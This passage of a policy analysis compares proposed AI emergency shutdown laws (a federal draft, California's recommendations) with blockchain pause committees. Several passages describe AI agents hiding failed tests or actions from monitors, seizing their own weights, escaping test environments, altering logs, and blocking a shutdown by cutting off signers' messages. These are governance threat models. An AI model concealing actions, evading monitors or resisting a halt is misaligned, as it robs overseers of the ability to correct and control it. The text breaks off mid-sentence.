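These thresholds would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in the power-cut hypothetical because it earns too little. The developer would be covered, but it can't control the firm's agent.

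### Which events would justify an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
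- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

The threshold for misuse is high. If a criminal group used a commercial model to attack water utilities, and the model did what the group asked and hid nothing from the AI company's monitors, the Secretary might have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Damage that started at $1 million would reach $100 million in just under a week if it doubled every day, or in 66 minutes if it doubled every 10 minutes. The company could still suspend the group's account itself, and the draft would ensure it had the means to do so.

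The threshold for autonomous behavior is very low. A coding agent that hides a failed test from a monitor would meet it, because the agent has concealed an action and the draft doesn't require any harm. Since AI agents conceal things like this fairly often, a Secretary looking for a pretext could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company. The main protection against abuse would then be the next requirement, that the ordered action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court might well reject a worldwide shutdown over one hidden test result, but only after the company had complied.

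The first item on the list might cover interference by people as well as by AI systems. The draft's third item requires that the AI system do the concealing, but the first doesn't specify who must do the interfering. An executive who tells staff to ignore a lawful shutdown instruction might therefore create a covered incident.

None of these events counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately searching for a system's flaws) or "other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke bad behavior to study it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that the draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so it's unclear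 who would have won, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

### One official decides after consulting two

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need the agreement of either. The approval threshold would therefore be 1-of-1.

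In the earlier model, where each person responds after 30 minutes on average, reaching all three officials for those conversations takes an average of 55 minutes, even if the request goes to everyone at once. Requiring all three to consent would take just as long, but if they judged independently, they would approve only one wrongful request in 125,000. With consultation alone, the Secretary would still approve 2 percent of wrongful requests, unless the others talked the Secretary out of some of those mistakes.

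| Rule | Average wait | Wrongful request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary alone | 30 min | 1 in 50 |
| Secretary, after reaching both other officials | 55 min | 1 in 50, if they don't change the decision |
| Any two of the three consent | 25 min | 1 in 845 |
| All three consent | 55 min | 1 in 125,000 |

Letting any two of the three approve an order would be faster and safer than what the draft proposes. It would also be a little faster than waiting for the Secretary alone, because an order could still be approved when any one of the three is unreachable.

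The safety figures are too optimistic, though, because all three officials serve the same president. With the earlier 5 percent chance of a shared failure, a wrongful request passes 6.9 percent of the time if the Secretary decides alone and 5.1 percent if two must agree. Most of the remaining risk is that the White House wants the halt, and adding more members of the same administration does not reduce that risk.

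The draft also leaves open what counts as consultation and what happens if one of the two officials doesn't answer. A Secretary might reasonably treat an unanswered call as enough. Naming deputies in advance, or setting a limit of perhaps 15 minutes, would keep the consultation from delaying a shutdown order in an emergency.

### How a company could object

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have to do this "as soon as practicable", but the draft sets no deadline in hours. The department would then verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site, and report to Congress on why it issued the order.

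The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition doesn't suspend the order. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. The Secretary therefore reviews their own decision and can reject the petition without giving a reason.

The company may also ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days. The draft doesn't require the company to petition the Secretary first, and it sets no deadline for the court. But a federal appeals court can normally suspend an agency's order while it considers the case, and in an urgent case it may do so within days.

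A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company at the $500 million threshold, that is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop its main product. The department could impose the fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. To force a halt quickly, it would have to ask the Attorney General to sue, which would reintroduce court delays.

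Another provision could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair for a minor reporting error, but a company that first discovers in an emergency that its switch doesn't work could argue that it has 30 days to repair it. The draft doesn't explicitly require companies to practice using the switch, which is how they would find such a defect in time.

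### California's proposal

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He revived the idea in September 2026 when he signed executive order N-9-26, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutdown power alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but it did not create one.

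The experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised California's Government Operations Agency, which also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. The agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. If a threat is imminent, a shutdown order would take effect at once and stand until a court rules. A company could contest lesser corrective orders before complying.

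That distinction reflects how much harm delay could do. A company told to improve its security over the next three months can argue first without much danger, whereas an argument before an emergency halt might outlast the emergency. But the distinction also gives an official who wants quick results a reason to call a problem imminent, since the company can't delay the more drastic order.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) assigns the shutdown power to "the state", without naming an official or setting a time limit. The power would be a last resort. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry. That condition protects companies that cooperate, but officials would need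 to decide how long to wait before treating silence as refusal.

The two proposals compare as follows:

| | AI Kill Switch Act (July 13 draft) | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred, outside structured testing | An imminent threat that the company refuses to contain |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | "The state" |
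| Speed | No fixed deadline for the halt | At once |
| Expiry | None | None; the order stands until a court rules |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A court, after the shutdown |
| Duty to report incidents | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours |

The reporting rules may affect speed more than anything else in the table. A government can't order a halt until it knows about the danger, and the company will often know first. California's law already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Cutting that deadline to 48 hours would let the government learn of an incident up to 13 days sooner, which is far more time than any change to the approval process could save.

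The report also recommends that developers of large systems show that they can shut those systems down, and that independent auditors test models throughout training and use. An auditor who already has access to a company's systems could help the state check an alarm quickly without relying entirely on the company's account. But auditors may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, which they want to keep as clients. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself, and recommends that the state license them.

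### The same emergency under both proposals

Suppose an agent built on a large California company's model breaks into a hospital's network, pursuing a goal nobody gave it and hiding its actions from the company's monitors. The number of affected hospitals doubles every eight hours. After eight hours, when two hospitals are affected, the company notices and suspends the account the agent was using. The company doesn't know that the agent has opened other accounts, and it refuses to stop the whole model.

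Two hours later, one of the hospitals calls both CISA and the state. By hour 14, both governments have evidence that the agent is still active and has been hiding from the monitors. The rest might go like this:

| Time since the first break-in | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | The Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred and calls the two other officials | The state finds an imminent threat and asks the company to stop the model |
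| 15 hours | The Secretary orders a shutdown | The company refuses, and the state orders a shutdown |
| 16 hours | The company stops the model; the agent has reached four hospitals | The company stops the model; the agent has reached four hospitals |
| 63 hours | The company's time to petition the Secretary runs out | The order stands unless a court has ruled |
| 183 hours | A petition filed at the last moment fails if the Secretary hasn't answered | The order stands unless a court has ruled |
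| 60 days after the order | The company's time to petition the D.C. Circuit runs out | The order stands unless a court has ruled |

In this scenario, both routes stop the agent at the same time because an alert victim called both governments. If nobody had called and the company had used all the time allowed for its report, California would have learned of the agent at hour 56, when it had reached 128 hospitals. The federal government would have learned of it after more than 15 days, but at that rate of growth the agent would have reached all of the roughly 6,000 U.S. hospitals in just over four days.

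The routes differ more if officials get a warning before anything happens. Suppose the company's staff find on a Sunday evening that an agent is about to gain access to its own weights. California could order a halt immediately if the company refused to act. The Secretary could gather evidence and consult the other officials, but could not sign the order until the agent succeeded or another listed incident occurred. If the officials had everything ready, the order might come only a few minutes after the incident. If they waited for the incident before starting their calls, the consultation alone would take most of an hour, which is far too long if the harm doubles every 10 minutes.

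Suppose instead that the agent had done nothing wrong and a competitor had forged the hospital's records. The model would still be shut down at the same hour. The company might expose the forgery the next day, but the federal draft doesn't require the Secretary to answer, so the five days could pass without a response. The company's best chance would be to ask the D.C. Circuit directly to suspend the order. In California, too, it would need a court ruling.

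If both proposals became law, either government could halt the AI model by itself. In the earlier mathematical model, the first of two officials to respond takes 15 minutes on average, half as long as a single official. But the chance that at least one approves a wrongful request rises from 2 to 4 percent. If both governments ordered a company to stop, it would have to get both orders lifted. If all 50 states had this power and someone took a wrongful request to each, the chance that at least one would approve it would be 64 percent, assuming they judged independently.

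### Why the missing end date matters

Both proposals use delegated emergency authority and after-the-fact review, but under neither does a shutdown order expire automatically. The company has to get the order lifted, however weak the evidence turns out to be. This prevents a dangerous system from coming back on because someone missed a deadline, but it also lets an official harm a company by issuing an order and taking no further action.

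The earlier assumptions give a rough idea of how much an expiry date would help. A wrongful request succeeds 6.9 percent of the time, including the 5 percent chance that false evidence or political pressure sways every official. If orders have no end date and a court takes 30 days to set aside a wrongful one, each wrongful request would halt operation for about 50 hours on average.

If the order instead expired after 72 hours unless both of the consulted officials agreed to renew it, the average loss would fall only to 37 hours, because whatever persuaded the Secretary would often persuade them too. If renewal required a judge's approval and the judge caught the error, the loss would be about five hours. The benefit depends mostly on who has to approve the renewal. A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to share the Secretary's reasons for wanting the halt, but a good forgery could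 fool a judge too.

Requiring a judge's approval would add no delay to the first order, but it would create a risk that the judge can't understand the evidence within 72 hours and a dangerous system restarts. A law could reduce this risk by allowing one short extension, or by letting the model restart in a restricted form while the judge decides. The draft's list of graduated measures already includes suitable restrictions.

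Another weakness is that the draft's safeguards would apply only to orders issued under it, leaving other federal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, and the government could use them again if it found the new procedure inconvenient. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to order an emergency shutdown, but that would also remove a fallback if the new law had gaps.

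### Other proposals in Congress

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop by objecting. The attempt failed, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The bill could still go through the ordinary procedure.

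Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a broader draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Blocking a model before release avoids much of the conflict between speed and checks, because nobody is using the model yet and a day's delay to get several approvals does little harm. But this power doesn't help once a released model behaves dangerously. And if Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal emergency power, California might lose its shutdown authority without a replacement.

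The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined on November 19, takes the opposite approach to state law. Jacobs described the bill as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that it includes targeted authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could therefore act before any harm occurs, as in California. But the authority might not be available soon, because most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

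### Arguments for and against

Lieu and Moran presented their bill as a response to the July break-in. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, while Moran says AI should keep advancing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) stresses that the bill targets the most powerful systems and would let the government slow a system down as well as stop it.

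The argument about process has merit, because the government has already shown that it can take a model offline with one signature. A statute that limits the grounds for doing so, requires a report to Congress and gives the company a route to court could restrain officials as well as empower them. The draft would restrain them only partly, because its grounds are so broad and its orders have no end date.

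Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development to pause. Neither figure measures support for giving a particular official the power to order a shutdown.

The federal draft names the official who would use the shutdown power, so Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that lawmakers have left the power unclear is only partly true of it. The draft is vaguer about what the official could shut off, since a proportionate action could range from suspending one account to shutting down the system. It lists many incidents that justify an order, but its criteria are too strict for misuse and too loose for concealment. The complaint applies more to California's recommendations, because "the state" could mean the governor, an emergency agency or a new regulator, which would differ greatly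 in expertise and political independence.

According to Bolt, Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, saying that such a power carries risks and that Congress needs to understand AI regulation better before it acts. Bolt agrees. Waiting would avoid passing a badly drafted law, and a power that lets one official switch off a company's main product could do lasting damage if misused. But companies can face government shutdowns even if Congress waits, as Anthropic found in June.

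Bureau of AI, which writes for risk managers, focuses on whether anyone could use these powers well. It notes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgment, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. It advises companies to write down observable triggers in advance, such as a model acting outside its test environment, to name a decision-maker and a deputy for each level of severity, and to test how long a shutdown takes and what else it stops from working. Lawmakers could copy much of this. A list of observable triggers would speed up the decision and give a court something definite to check afterward, although a capable system might learn to avoid the triggers on the list.

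The AI companies have said less about the shutdown power than about the rest of California's report. Anthropic welcomed the report for moving the discussion forward on issues such as independent evaluation, but that does not amount to endorsing emergency shutdowns.

The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline of a September article, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), quotes the objection that superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overwhelm Britain. This is a serious argument against one country trying to stop AI development alone, since others would carry on, but a much weaker one against an emergency power over computers inside the country. A British order could stop an agent running in a British data center wherever its developer was based, and Britain could still go on developing AI.

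### Where the proposals stand

As of December 5, 2026, none of these shutdown powers is law.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Blocked in the Senate in September when Kennedy sought unanimous consent |
| Senate draft with power to block models | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on November 19 |
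| California's shutdown power | Recommended on November 18; needs legislation |
| British kill switch | Rejected by the government |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Lieu has urged Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of 2026. If the bill lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and could then add an end date and tighten the list of incidents.

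California may move sooner. Its legislators can propose new bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". They will have to decide who can order a shutdown and how long the order lasts.

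## Emergency pause committees on blockchains

No official has yet used the shutdown powers that lawmakers are proposing for AI, so there is no record of how quickly they would halt a system. There is such a record for some blockchains, where k of n key holders can halt a running system remotely and have done so while thefts were under way. Public timestamps show when many of these halts took effect.

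A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Its validators are the operators who check and add new transactions. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that people run by sending it a transaction. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) describes how developers build whole applications with smart contracts. Many of these applications hold money, which they lend or exchange without a bank. A contract under multi-signature control, or a multisig, accepts an order only if it has been signed with at least k of n named keys.

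Ordinarily, nobody can stop a smart contract, not even its developers. If the code has a mistake, a thief can keep exploiting it until the money is gone. Many developers therefore build in a pause function, and they often give a small committee the power to use it. The decision could instead go to everyone who holds the project's voting tokens, a group known as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), but a DAO vote usually takes days.

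### Lido's one-use panic button

Lido pools its users' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns rewards by helping to run the network. Since 2023 its DAO has let a committee pause withdrawals without a vote. Lido's *GateSeal* sets out the limits on this power:

- Each GateSeal works once and covers a fixed list of contracts.
- The pause ends by itself after a set time, which can't exceed 14 days.
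- The DAO can vote to end it sooner.
- A GateSeal that nobody uses expires within a year.

The pause ends automatically because the contract stores when it will resume. An ordinary pausable contract stores only whether it is paused, so somebody has to unpause it. A corrupt committee could at most delay withdrawals for two weeks.

Lido's main committee needs three of its six signers to trigger a pause. When Lido set it up, three signers were Lido contributors and three came from outside, so the insiders could trigger a pause without any outsider agreeing.

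Five of the same six people can turn the temporary pause into an indefinite one. This resembles the two-stage rule in the earlier model, where one signer could start a short halt and five of seven could extend it. Lido allows the extension only while Dual Governance, a procedure that lets its users delay the DAO's decisions, is blocking the DAO from acting. Since the same people hold both powers, a forgery that fooled all six would get through both stages.

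The committee held a drill on a test network on June 5, 2024. Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* reports that the signers got everyone online, agreed on what to do, and prepared, checked and sent the order in slightly under 25 minutes. In the earlier model, where each signer takes 30 minutes on average, three of six approvals would take about 19 minutes, so the 30-minute assumption seems reasonable. But the DAO had announced that a drill would take place by the end of June, and signers who expect a test probably answer faster.

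### Why the pause kept getting longer

GateSeal's first pause lasted six days. When the DAO extended its votes from three days to five, it also lengthened the pause to 11 days. Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains that 11 days is twice the time the DAO needs to react, plus one day.

In April 2026 Lido developers proposed a replacement whose pause would last 21 days. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* allows ten days for two votes, in case too few people take part in the first, then four days for Dual Governance and seven for analysis and preparation. If the pause ended before the DAO had fixed the problem, the contract would reopen with the flaw still in it.

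So each safeguard that slowed the DAO's ordinary decisions also prolonged the harm a wrongful pause could do. The same would happen with AI compute if renewing a halt required a hearing or another round of consultation, because the first halt would have to last longer.

The committee's own power expires as well. To renew it, someone has to deploy a new GateSeal and have it checked, and the DAO has to vote twice. Lido made renewal inconvenient on purpose, to push the DAO toward a permanent solution. In 2024 the final vote ended on April 26, five days before the old GateSeal expired. If the vote had failed, nobody could have paused withdrawals quickly after May 1. By 2026 four GateSeals protected more than ten contracts, according to Four Pillars, a research firm.

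CircuitBreaker is permanent, but a committee must send it a signal at least once a year. If the committee misses the deadline, it loses its power to pause contracts, and only the DAO can restore that power. Pausing a contract uses up the committee's authority over that contract but not over the others. Lido has deployed the new system and asked the DAO to vote on transferring 11 contracts.

Four Pillars warns that a yearly signal could become routine business that only the committee notices, whereas when a GateSeal neared its end, the whole DAO had to discuss whether its emergency powers still made sense. The signal also proves less than a drill does, because it shows that enough signers still have their keys but not that they would respond in the middle of the night.

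### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova are blockchains built on top of Ethereum. Their Security Council has 12 elected members, and nine of them can change the chains' software with no delay. The ordinary process for such a change typically takes at least 42 days under Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. The Council may skip this process only in a "true security emergency" and must then publish a full report on what it did and why. The DAO can reduce or abolish this power.

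The Constitution also provides that no more than three candidates from one organization should win seats. Under the threshold, four members can block any action by refusing, so an organization with three seats can't veto a decision by itself.

Lido's committee needs few approvals to act, but it can only delay withdrawals. Arbitrum's Council needs nine members to approve, and they can rewrite the rules of a chain that holds other people's money.

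The high threshold hasn't prevented quick action. On October 13, 2025, the Arbitrum Foundation notified the Council of a software flaw at 12:23 p.m. New York time, and the repair was complete at 2:30 p.m., according to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). Another repair, in May 2026, took 66 hours from the first notice. No money was at risk in either case, so neither shows how fast the Council could act during an attack.

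Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* calls for members to be spread across time zones. This works well when any one signer can act, since somebody is always awake. It helps much less when nine of the 12 members must agree, because if a third are asleep, the eight who are awake must wake someone before they can act.

### Stopping is easier than resuming

Several systems let a few people stop an activity that more people must approve before it goes ahead.

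| Activity | Who can stop it | Who can let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Lido deposits | Any one guardian | 4 of 6 guardians approve each deposit |
| Decisions under Lido's Dual Governance | 4 of 7 signers | 5 of 7 signers |
| Lido withdrawals | 3 of 6 signers | Nobody needs to after 11 days; the DAO can vote to resume sooner |
| Moving stolen money on Arbitrum | 9 of 12 Council members | The DAO, after at least 42 days in most cases |

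The deposit rule guards against collusion among signers. According to Lido, a corrupt group of guardians could approve bad data and help an operator steal deposits. Any single guardian can stop deposits, so one honest guardian is enough to prevent this. Lido's *LIP-28* gives the same signers both powers over Dual Governance and requires only one more signature to carry out a blocked decision than to block it.

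Lido treats withdrawals differently, probably because locking people out of money they already have does more harm than delaying new deposits.

An AI company could let any one safety officer stop a suspect model and require four of six to restart it. This rule would suit a loss of control, where restarting too early is dangerous. It would work poorly if a government might abuse the halt, because the government would need to win over only one officer, while the victim would need four to restart the model. The victim has a better chance of getting the model running again if it resumes automatically.

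### Four thefts

On October 6, 2022, around 6 p.m. New York time, a thief used forged proofs to take 2 million BNB, worth about $560 million, from a bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains. The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million* reports that the BNB Chain team then had the validators stop the whole network. BNB Chain (2022) says it had to contact validators one by one, and that having 26 active validators in different time zones delayed the halt.

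The pause still worked fairly well, since only about $100 million left the chain, according to the security firm Zellic. But it also stopped everybody else's transactions. Cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reports that the chain resumed at about 06:40 UTC the next day, more than eight hours after the theft.

The validators of the Sui blockchain used a narrower measure in May 2025, when a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. They refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which froze $162 million, but about $60 million had already escaped. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how the validators acted first and voted later on whether to return the money. The Sui Foundation abstained, and validators holding 90.9 percent of the voting power voted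 yes. The recovered funds went to an account that needs four of six signatures.

The theft from Balancer on November 3, 2025, shows the risk of letting a power to pause expire. Balancer is an exchange that runs on many blockchains and keeps its money in pools that traders exchange against. The team could pause each of the affected pools only during a fixed window. After that, the pool would run without anyone in control, so that users wouldn't have to trust the team forever.

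The thief exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The monitoring company Hypernative detected the attack. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Hypernative's emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every newer pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. The older pools still held millions of dollars, but nobody could pause them because their pause windows had closed. Balancer said these pools took the main losses, ForkLog reports.

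GateSeal's expiry protects users from a bad pause, whereas Balancer's removed protection against a bad pool on a date chosen before anyone knew whether the code was safe. Elem and Talmon recommend ending a pause power only once the developers have reached a security milestone, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct. They also suggest requiring committees to seek a new mandate periodically. For AI, a law could likewise require periodic votes on who holds the shutdown power without setting a date when every switch stops working.

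On other networks, responders tried to freeze the Balancer thief's accounts. Sonic Labs froze them within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the funds there were still lost because the thief had signed approvals that let an unfrozen account move the money. An AI agent with stolen credentials could similarly get around the suspension of a single cloud account.

The largest test in 2026 came on April 18, when a thief took about $292 million in tokens from Kelp DAO's bridge. Kelp's emergency multisig froze the core contracts 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). BlockSec estimates that this saved about $95 million. But the first theft took a single transaction, so even a pause one minute later would not have stopped it.

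Part of the money reached Arbitrum, whose Security Council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, more than two days after the theft. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. New York time on April 21, but it must have happened on April 20, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on April 21.

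| Halt | Who acted | How soon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators, contacted one by one | The same evening | About $100 million of $560 million left the chain |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators | Before any vote | $162 million of $220 million frozen |
| Balancer's newer pools, 2025 | Emergency pause after Hypernative's alert | About 20 minutes after the first alert | These pools avoided the heaviest losses |
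| Balancer's older pools, 2025 | Nobody could | Never | Most of the losses |
| Kelp, 2026 | Emergency multisig | 46 minutes after the theft | $292 million lost, about $95 million saved |
| Arbitrum, 2026 | 9 of 12 Council members | More than two days after the theft | $71 million frozen |

### How long pauses usually take

*SoK* (2022), an early survey of attacks on decentralized finance, found that pauses usually came far too late. Of the 183 victims, 87 were able to pause, but only 51 of those did so within 48 hours and just one within the first hour. Pausing within 46 minutes, as Kelp did, would have been exceptional then.

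Elem and Talmon give much shorter times. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 responses. The median time to contain an attack was about 30 minutes for a fixed group of key holders and 60 to 90 minutes for a committee with a defined mandate. Responses that needed a general vote took days or weeks.

Teams have probably become faster, but the two studies also measure from different starting points. *SoK* counts from the incident, whereas Elem and Talmon count from the first credible alert, which leaves out the time before anyone notices. That time can be most of the delay. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went undetected for six days. The 52 responses are also the best documented ones, and a team that reacted quickly has more reason to publish its timeline.

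The fastest groups were not the most successful at containment. Fixed groups of key holders had an average success rate of 38 percent over 38 cases, while committees with a mandate averaged 54 percent. With only nine committee cases, the difference could be due to chance. Votes had the highest rate, at 88 percent, but there were only five, and they mostly decided how to recover money that a faster measure had already frozen.

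Narrow measures, such as freezing an account or switching off one function, took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for halting a whole application or network. They were also slightly more successful on average. This suggests that responders can use a graduated response and still act quickly, provided that somebody has built the narrow switch beforehand.

Some attacks are over before any committee can meet. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* reports more than $136 million lost in 2023 to attacks that took only a few transactions or blocks, usually seconds or minutes. Only an automatic check can stop such attacks. Elem and Talmon describe one, introduced on the Linea network in January 2026, that simulates each transaction first and rejects it if it would break a rule the developers have written.

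### Objections about centralization

Many people use blockchains because no company or government is supposed to be able to stop them. To these users, an emergency switch does harm even if nobody presses it, because it makes them depend on whoever holds the keys. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found working functions for freezing funds in 16 and classified another 19 as able to add them with small changes. VeChain, which the scan listed among the 16, objected that its community had voted for the blocklist and that no single administrator controlled it.

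After the Sui freeze, David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory said that censoring transactions because one application had failed was a slippery slope. Critics also doubted that the validators had acted independently. Validators need a bond of 30 million SUI tokens, and Blockworks quotes a remark that a strong suggestion from the Sui Foundation could amount to "a $114m gun pointing at their heads". If so, requiring many validators to agree protects against abuse about as well as the foundation's own judgment does.

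The BNB halt raised the same question. Fortune (2022) reported that on the night of the theft, Binance's chief executive wrote that "we" had asked all validators to suspend the chain. BNB Chain later replied that nobody controls its decisions, least of all Binance, and that an attacker would have to compromise eight nodes to disrupt the network. Both accounts can be true, because validators can own their machines and be legally independent but still stop when the founder asks, which makes them a weak check.

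Arbitrum's critics mostly accepted the freeze but worried about the power it had revealed. To move the thief's ether, the Council briefly installed a function that could impersonate the sender of a transaction. Robby Greenfield pointed out on Arbitrum's forum that nothing limits this power to recovering stolen money. Other members asked the Council to publish criteria for using it. The Constitution gives a critical vulnerability that could compromise one of Arbitrum's chains as an example of when the Council may act. This thief had exploited Kelp's bridge, so it is debatable whether the freeze fit the rule, even with nine approvals and a prompt report.

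Releasing the money then proved harder than freezing it. The Defiant reports that on May 1 a law firm served a restraining notice for clients who hold court judgments against North Korea and Iran. The firm did so because investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers. The DAO had to go through its long voting process while a court considered who could claim the ether. The court allowed the vote to go ahead. A halt meant to last days can therefore last much longer if it gives outsiders something to claim.

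Supporters of pause committees answer that the details of a switch matter more than whether one exists. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) ties the risk to a power's scope and duration, and to whether others can inspect its use and revoke the power. By that standard, a GateSeal is far less dangerous than a key that can rewrite the software. One Lido contributor said a decentralized system can justify such a switch for "as long as the protocol can fail faster than governance can respond".

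Committees can also give the power back. StakeWise, an application that lost money in the Balancer theft, recovered $20.7 million through an emergency multisig with seven participants, then started a vote to renounce the powers it had used. Renouncing them reassures users but leaves StakeWise with fewer options in the next attack.

Public opinion seems split. Elem and Talmon used a program to rate the tone of 271 forum and social media posts from −1 to +1. The average was +0.03, which is better described as neutral, though they read it as a sign that communities tend to accept intervention. Posts about recovering money were more positive than posts about emergency pauses in general.

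### What carries over to AI compute

The response times are the most useful part of the record. A small group that has practiced can agree on a halt in about half an hour, and nine of 12 people can sometimes complete a repair in about two hours. Either response is fast enough if the harm from an AI agent doubles every day, but if the harm doubles every 10 minutes, it grows about 4,000-fold in two hours.

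There is much less evidence about abuse. Nobody triggered a GateSeal in its first three years, so its limits on a corrupt committee are untested. Elem and Talmon's collection consists of exploits, so it would mostly leave out pauses ordered when there was no exploit. The clearest examples of political freezes come from token issuers, which can block addresses themselves. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

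Blockchain signers also have better evidence than AI responders would. The stolen money's path is public, and any signer can check it without relying on what the victim says. One Lido developer has proposed letting anyone trigger a pause, without a committee, by proving that a transaction broke one of the system's rules. Nobody can yet prove in this way that an AI system has escaped control. AI responders would have to judge one company's logs, which the AI system might have altered.

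Most of these thieves attacked code, not the pause committee, but signers can be attacked too. In October 2024, thieves compromised the hardware wallets of developers at Radiant Capital and took $50 million, and the DAO's council needed almost two hours to pause the system on every chain. According to Runtime Verification, Drift lost $285 million in April 2026 after attackers spent several weeks deceiving its multisig signers. Those thieves had to obtain signatures, which is hard, but an AI system trying to avoid a halt would only need to prevent them, perhaps by cutting off the signers' messages or giving them a reason to hesitate.

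In the Kelp theft, a single verifier had to confirm each transfer using information from several computers. According to BlockSec, the attacker fed false data to some of these computers and flooded the others with traffic, so the verifier turned to the ones with false data. More signers would not have helped if they had all used the same computers.

The harm is also easier to repair on a blockchain. Sui's validators could return most of the stolen money because it was still on the chain, but nobody can revive a patient or recall a stolen model after copies have spread. Validators can also enforce a freeze across the whole network by themselves, while an order to stop AI chips needs the cooperation of whoever runs the data center, and perhaps of several companies in different countries.

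Elem and Talmon's method for choosing an emergency design would need changes too. They add up its costs as follows:

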